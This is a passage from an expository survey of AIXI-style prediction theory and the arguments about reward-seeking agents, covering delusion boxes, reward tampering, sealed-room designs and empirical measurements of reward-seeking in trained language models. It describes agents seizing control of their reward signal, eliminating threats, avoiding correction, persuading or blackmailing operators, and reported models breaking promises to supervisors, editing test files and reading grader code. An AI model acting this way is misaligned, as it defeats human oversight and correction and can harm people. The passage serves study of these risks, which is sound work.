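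The average over tasks is much better, with an expected excess error of at most $\eta$ if tasks occur as often in testing as in training. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can have strong benchmark averages and still fail on unusual tasks. Their theorem shows that a low average loss can't rule out this problem, but not that real networks have it.

A partial remedy is to give an important family of rare tasks a fixed share $\lambda$ of the training data. The term $\eta/w$ in the bound on that family's average error then becomes $\eta/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $\eta=0.01$, this term equals 1, however rare the tasks originally were.

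The choice of universal machine matters more for approximate predictors than for exact ones. An interpreter of $c$ bits adds about $c$ bits to an exact predictor's loss bound, but it can multiply the approximation term by up to $4^c$, or about a million when $c=10$.

### How prediction errors add up over a plan

Suppose a predictor has an average excess loss of 0.001 nats per step compared with the true probabilities, and an agent uses it to evaluate a plan over the next 459 steps. The chain rule says that the excess loss for a whole sequence is the sum of the expected losses at each step, here $459\times0.001=0.459$ nats. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions separated by a loss of $D$ nats differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ in the probability of any event. The same limit applies to the expected value of any quantity between 0 and 1, so the agent can misjudge the plan's value by up to

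$$\sqrt{\frac{0.459}{2}}\approx0.48 .$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards after step 459 can add at most another 0.01. The table gives the same limit for other discount factors, along with the loss per step that would reduce it to 0.05.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Largest error in value at 0.001 nats per step | Loss per step needed for an error of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 0.15 | 0.00011 nats |
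| 0.99 | 459 | 0.48 | 0.000011 nats |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | no useful limit | 0.0000011 nats |

These figures allow for the worst case, in which all the errors come at the start and affect every later reward. If the loss is the same at every step, early rewards are affected less than later ones. Adding up the limits for each reward then gives about 0.20 for $\gamma=0.99$, which is still large for a predictor that is nearly perfect at each step.

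The limit applies only on-policy, to plans that behave like the policy that produced the data. Choosing between two plans requires estimates for both, and the data may cover neither well. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows how planning can make the resulting errors more harmful. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and a risky one does so with probability 0.4, but the model estimates the risky action's probability at 0.6. If the risky action makes up one per cent of the training data, this error adds only 0.0008 nats to the average loss per decision. A planner that trusts the model always takes the risky action and loses 0.1 in expected reward each time.

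When plans are longer, much larger mistakes can have little effect on the training loss. In another of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes a series of binary choices and then receives a reward of 0 or 1. Suppose there are 20 choices, and the model correctly predicts a 1/2 chance of success for every sequence except 20 zeros, which it gives a 3/4 chance when the true chance is 1/4. Random behaviour produces that sequence about once in a million episodes, so the mistake adds only 0.0000005 nats per episode to the training loss. But the planner picks that sequence because it has the highest predicted chance of success, and so gets an expected reward of 1/4 when any other sequence would give 1/2.

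A planner that searches for the highest predicted value tends to find actions that its model overrates. If an action never occurs in the training data, the model can be wrong about it without increasing the training loss.

Suwandi also proves a bound that allows for such gaps. Let $\eta$ be the excess loss in nats for a whole episode, and let $\delta$ be the probability that a plan reaches some situation more than $c$ times as likely under the plan as in the training data. The error in the plan's value is then at most

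$$\delta+\sqrt{c\,\eta/2} .$$

With $\delta=0.05$, $c=10$ and $\eta=0.001$, this is about 0.12. The guarantee is useful, but it allows only 0.001 nats for the whole episode, whereas the earlier calculation allowed 0.001 nats per step.

The effects of a rare task and a rare action on the error can multiply. If a task makes up one in a thousand training episodes and the planner takes an action that occurs in one episode in a hundred, the error can grow by a factor of up to 100,000. The full factor applies once the agent's observations have revealed which task it faces. Before that, only the rarity of the action matters, because all the tasks contribute training data for the same situation.

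Language models trained on whole transcripts can also be wrong about the effects of their own actions, because they predict actions and results together, as joint AIXI does. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug based on a scan that the transcripts leave out. In the transcripts, a prescription is evidence that the patient has the illness the drug treats. If the model writes the prescription itself, the prescription is not evidence of illness, but the model may still predict that the patient will respond as the ill patients did. Even a model that predicts the transcripts perfectly can make this error.

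### Is there a horizon or a utility function?

Training on text alone sets no planning horizon. The loss sums over a fixed-length sequence but contains no rewards, and the network's predictions don't change what comes next in the training text. When developers later train the network with rewards, they choose the length of an episode and any discount. The resulting network may act well within such episodes without calculating the value of anything. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far models tuned this way learn to make decisions implicitly.

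A network's training objective isn't automatically its own utility function. Log loss measures how well the network predicts and does not describe an outcome that the network tries to bring about. Whether training with rewards produces a network that seeks reward is a separate empirical question.

Every deterministic policy maximizes some utility function. If we assign a utility of 1 to histories in which the agent follows the policy and 0 to all others, the policy is optimal, but the utility function explains nothing. A useful claim would be that one fairly simple utility function predicts a network's choices in situations that weren't used to construct the function. The results on prediction give no reason to expect this. For example, a network that has learned to continue both a miser's diary and a philanthropist's will make different choices depending on which one it is continuing.

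### AIXI as an upper limit

Genewein and colleagues place superintelligence between human-level AI and AIXI on their scale. They define it as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task, and they expect more powerful systems to approach AIXI from below.

They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a network's design and training procedure together. A trained network should be compared with a version of AIXI that has seen the same data. Even then, the network may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is sure to win only as the set of tasks expands towards all computable ones, with the universal weights. The limit therefore doesn't prevent a specialized system from beating AIXI at every task people care about, if those tasks have little weight in the average.

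The limit is also little guide to how fast real systems can improve. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence, and that the theory has not been the main source of progress in modern AI. They still see a possible route from current methods towards the ideal, in which developers train an increasingly universal predictor on broad data and then add explicit planning. They find no fundamental theoretical obstacle, but call the arguments incomplete and list robust planning among the weaknesses of today's models. Suwandi's examples suggest why planning may be the harder part, since a planner can go wrong by relying on a predictor even when that predictor has an excellent average loss.

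## Which premises drive the warnings about reward-seeking agents?

The best-known warning about universal agents is that one that predicts accurately would realize it can get more reward by controlling the source of its reward than by doing its task. The argument requires an agent that treats reward as its goal, plans far ahead and has the means to interfere with that source, but it doesn't depend on a universal prior or unlimited computation.

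### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a universal agent with a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. With each action, the agent both does something in the world and programs the box, which can replace the next observation with anything the agent chooses. The box stands for any means of controlling one's own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward.

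They considered four agents that plan in the same way but have different utility functions.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 and leaves the other information intact |
| Goal-seeking | Early arrival at a goal defined by its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
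| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of hypotheses about the world it can rule out | Avoids constant use, because observations it wrote itself teach it little |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if a world without a box would always pay the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box once

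$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If $\bar r=0.5$, the threshold is about 0.67. The goal-seeking agent's threshold can be much lower because its utility halves with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes 10 steps and faking it takes 3, the agent will fake it whenever the probability is above $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8 per cent.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call them "statements" and "arguments". They assume that the agent has explored enough to believe that the box lets it control its inputs. AIXI can stop exploring too early, so it might never discover this.

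The argument does not require the agent to be part of its world, because a world with a delusion box is a computable environment and is therefore in AIXI's hypothesis class.

Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code inside the world, where other things can read and change it, though an infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs the code. The agent can now lose the ability to pursue its goal. They compare this agent with a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code.

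In Ring and Orseau's simplest case, the only possible replacement for the agent's code is a program that always acts in the same way and receives a reward of 0. An optimal reinforcement-learning agent uses the delusion box to get a reward of 1 for as long as its code is intact. It gets the full reward exactly when the survival agent does, so the two behave identically. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents of both kinds to behave identically in the limit, but they don't prove it.

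This result weakens Hutter's suggestion that a robot with an AIXI brain would leave its reward system alone for fear of dying early. An agent that falsifies only its reward can still see dangers coming, so it can collect the false reward and protect itself. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice, because they must hide the world from themselves to benefit from the box. They might first look for a safe place, which Ring and Orseau say could involve hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

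### The message and what it refers to

The delusion box shows what an agent would do once it knows it can control its reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) explain why an agent that has to learn its goal would come to care about the reward signal.

In the main example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the world is going. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The reward could be the number on the box, which is the intended reading, or the number that reaches the camera, which is the signal reading.

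While nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so by Bayes' rule their relative odds don't change. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. It then receives a reward of 1, as the signal hypothesis predicts. Punishing the agent for such experiments doesn't help, because the punishment also reaches it as a signal.

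Interpreting reward as the signal itself correctly describes what the agent will receive. A better learner therefore reaches this interpretation sooner, and a hypothesis class that excluded it would lack a grain of truth.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue from six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent can think of hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person can.

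2. An advanced agent planning under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.

3. It probably has no large bias in favour of the intended reading over the signal reading.

4. An experiment to separate the two readings costs little according to both of them.

5. If we could not conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.

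6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four premises lead the agent to test the signal reading and then act on it. The last two imply that it can take lasting control of the signal, even if people try to stop it. Some risk that the signal will fail always remains, and the agent can reduce it with more resources. According to a University of Oxford summary of the paper, people would lose the resulting competition for resources such as energy and be unable to grow food.

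In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for a prize competition, Cohen assigns a probability to each assumption and argues that the chance of such a catastrophe is above 35 per cent. The probabilities are personal estimates, so the figure is much less secure than the conditional argument behind it.

### What the argument needs

The setting includes two premises beyond the six: the agent learns its goal from the signal, and it plans over the long term. A simple calculation shows how much long-term planning matters.

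Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.9 per step for doing its task and has $N$ steps left, without discounting. Testing the signal reading takes one step. If the signal reading is true, the agent gets 1 at that step and at every later one. If it is false, the agent gets 0 for that step and then returns to its task. The test is worthwhile when the agent's probability for the signal reading is above $9/(N+9)$.

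| Steps left | Probability of the signal reading above which a test pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.0089 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000009 |

With one step left, the agent should run the test only if it is nearly sure the signal reading is correct, but with a million steps left, it should run the test even if it considers that reading very unlikely.

The same numbers show why the prior need not be universal. Ring and Orseau's agents can have any prior belief over programs, including AIXI's, and the third assumption only excludes a large bias towards the intended reading. To prevent the test when a million steps remain, that bias must make the intended reading at least 110,000 times as likely as the signal reading. Under a universal prior, the intended reading's program must therefore be about 17 bits shorter than the signal reading's. Some universal machines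 would provide such a bias, but nobody knows how to choose one that does so for every way of tampering.

A prior could also deter tampering, as a dogmatic prior does, by giving a large weight to worlds that punish it severely. But the punishments would have to cover every way of interfering with the reward signal without also preventing useful work.

The argument also depends on how likely an attempt is to succeed. Suppose the agent is certain of the signal reading, but people will notice any tampering with probability $s$ and cut off its reward forever. Tampering is then worth an average of $1-s$ per step, compared with 0.9 for working, so the agent tampers only if $s$ is below 10 per cent. The fifth and sixth assumptions therefore matter, and they are plausible for an agent with an internet connection but much less so for a chess program whose only actions are legal moves.

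Even a narrow set of actions can give an agent more control than expected. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could use such a bug to set its own score.

The warnings still apply when utility is bounded, since all the rewards in the argument lie between 0 and 1. The argument also doesn't need unlimited computation, because its first assumption requires only hypotheses as good as a person's.

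### Short episodes in a sealed room

If long-range planning makes these agents dangerous, shortening their horizon should reduce the danger. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) on this principle. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts in episodes with a fixed number of steps and maximizes only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent can influence the outside world only after it has received all the reward it maximizes.

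Even with the room and the short episodes, an agent that misunderstands its situation could have a reason to influence the outside world. Its past rewards also fit a model in which each episode's reward depends on what a file elsewhere in the building will contain an hour later, and the agent might believe that model. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call a model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events in this way.

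BoMAI plans with the single most probable model, under a prior that penalizes models for the memory they use. The safety proof combines three facts:

- The most probable model eventually predicts accurately on the histories that BoMAI produces.
- With a severe enough memory penalty, the most probable model eventually uses no more memory than the true one, with probability as close to 1 as we like.
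- Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign eventually uses more memory than the true one.

Together they imply that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models. The third is an assumption, which the paper calls the Space Requirements Assumption. It rests on the idea that a model of the room and the outside world needs more memory than a model of the room alone. As evidence, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter report that among the better agents on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This supports the general idea but falls far short of testing the assumption itself.

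The prior therefore matters more to this remedy than to the original warning. Many priors lead to tampering, but the proof that BoMAI becomes unambitious requires a prior with a particular penalty.

Like Mentee, BoMAI leaves its exploration to a human mentor and eventually collects at least about as much reward per episode as the mentor would. However, the theorem covers only its behaviour in the limit, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue informally that the agent would learn that opening the door ends its reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to plan anything there.

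The agent can still influence the operator inside the room, and it has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. The paper treats this as a fault that people can fix by trial and error, because it poses no danger outside the room. It treats blackmail as more serious, but notes that the operator could defeat a threat by doing nothing after leaving.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

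Another remedy is to keep the long horizon but change what the agent maximizes. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, which is the program that turns information about the world into a number, or it can falsify the information that program receives.

Against the first kind, they examine a proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber called current-reward-function optimization. Let $\Theta_t$ be the settings of the reward function at step $t$ and $S_t$ the state of the world. An ordinary agent at step $k$ maximizes the first of these sums, and Schmidhuber's agent maximizes the second:

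$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The second agent judges every future state by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by arranging to have one that gives higher rewards later.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The agent can visit a user, who corrects the mistake, or step on tiles that change the settings directly. With two rocks and one diamond, the final arrangement has the following values per step.

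| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Value by its current function |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the settings alone and collect the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Visit the user, then collect only the diamond | 1 | −1 |
| Set both rewards to +1 and collect everything | 3 | 1 |

An ordinary agent chooses the third plan. An agent that uses its current function and foresees how its goal would change chooses the first. This agent doesn't tamper, but it avoids the user, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

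Everitt and colleagues therefore describe another agent, which plans as if it would keep its present goal whatever happens to the settings. It expects to go on collecting rocks even after meeting the user, so it has no reason to seek or avoid the meeting. If the user corrects the settings, the agent pursues the new goal. But it doesn't prepare for such changes, and may put itself in a position where it can't achieve the new goal.

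These results require a reward function that depends only on the state of the world and whose settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the settings, for example, an agent might change them to show that it was willing to cooperate. The result for the agent that foresees changes in its goal also requires that the settings reveal nothing about how the world works.

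The delusion box still works when the reward function is fixed. In another version of the grid world, the function counts the diamonds in a camera image, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. Hibbard proposes computing the reward from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. If the agent knows that the pictures are fake, they add nothing to the reward. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which may be difficult when those beliefs are the internal state of a neural network.

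Both remedies drop the premise that the agent learns its goal from the signal. Instead, the designers supply a function that the agent can apply to imagined futures. Designers who can't write that function might have the agent infer what they want from data they provide. Everitt and colleagues warn that the result is very sensitive to the agent's prior and to its assumptions about how the data relate to the intended goal. The agent never observes the intended reward, so experience can't correct those assumptions. This brings back the ambiguity described by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, whose third assumption excludes the bias that the designers now have to build in.

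### Does training make reward the goal?

AIXI seeks reward by definition, but a trained network need not, as the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022. During training, reward determines how an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, making the computations that led to reward more likely. Nothing in this process requires the network to represent reward or try to get more of it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can reliably earn reward without any concept of it. They cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. That agent would have no reason to use a delusion box that displayed a high score.

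The objection is correct about what follows from the training method. It doesn't affect the theorems about AIXI, but it shows that training a network with reward isn't enough to make them apply to it. It doesn't rule out that some networks come to seek reward, and there are arguments that they might.

One premise is that a model can score well on almost every training task by trying to satisfy the grader, the process that scores its outputs. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal and leads to high scores without roundabout reasoning. The same argument makes related goals plausible, so a network might seek something close to reward rather than reward itself.

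*Physics of RL* presents a toy model of when reward-seeking should come to dominate. A habit that helps in only one kind of task gets reinforced only in that task. If 10,000 training episodes all involve the same task, the habit may be reinforced thousands of times. If they are spread over 1,000 tasks, it can be reinforced at most about ten times, while a strategy of working out what earns reward can succeed in every task. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough, though the rarer it is at first, the more diverse they need to be.

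Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on real language models, and they aim to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits. Applied to reward-seeking, the framework would let researchers examine how a particular system was trained instead of assuming that reward is its goal.

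A trait can spread even if the grader never rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation says that the average level of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and relative success:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z$ is the trait and $w$ is the factor by which training makes an answer more or less common. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and a trait appears in 80 per cent of good answers and 20 per cent of bad ones. If training raises the share of good answers to 70 per cent, the trait's overall frequency rises from 50 to 62 per cent. In the paper's small simulation, traits became more common when they were associated with higher reward and less common when they were associated with lower reward. A trait that appeared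 in no answers could not spread, even if it would have been useful.

### Evidence from trained models

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model seeks reward. If the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that seeks reward will act the same way as one that tries to do what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

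Researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The documents don't show any model acting on the preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the original model was sensitive to what it believed the grader rewards.

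The opposition between grader and users is essential. In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models tended to infer that the others shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, models from later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The models' choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

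Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave the leadership the opposite preference. The late model's rate of 87 per cent was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so most of its change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

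The method also detected a difference in a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model trained to cheat, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

These results mainly concern the premise that reward becomes the goal. They are evidence that training can move a model in that direction, and that the model's bias towards the developers' intention can be weak. They come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the method isn't perfectly reliable. When Højmark and colleagues tested the method on a model they had trained to please users, the model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The change between early and late stages is more convincing than the size of any single measurement,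 because flaws in the documents would affect both stages.

A model can care about the grader's approval without wanting to control the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their experiments don't measure how far ahead a model plans.

There is separate, small-scale evidence on the power to intervene. Both of Redwood Research's cheating models learned to edit the files that contained the tests. At some stages of the o3 run, the model searched for the grading program and read it in up to a third of samples on the tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. These models interfered with or inspected the process that scores them, but doing so didn't require a plan that extends beyond the current task.

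The long horizon remains the least tested premise. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a model's motives could change after release. Copies that begin with short-term aims might influence one another through shared context and develop coordinated, long-term aims. If so, short training episodes would not guarantee a short horizon after release.
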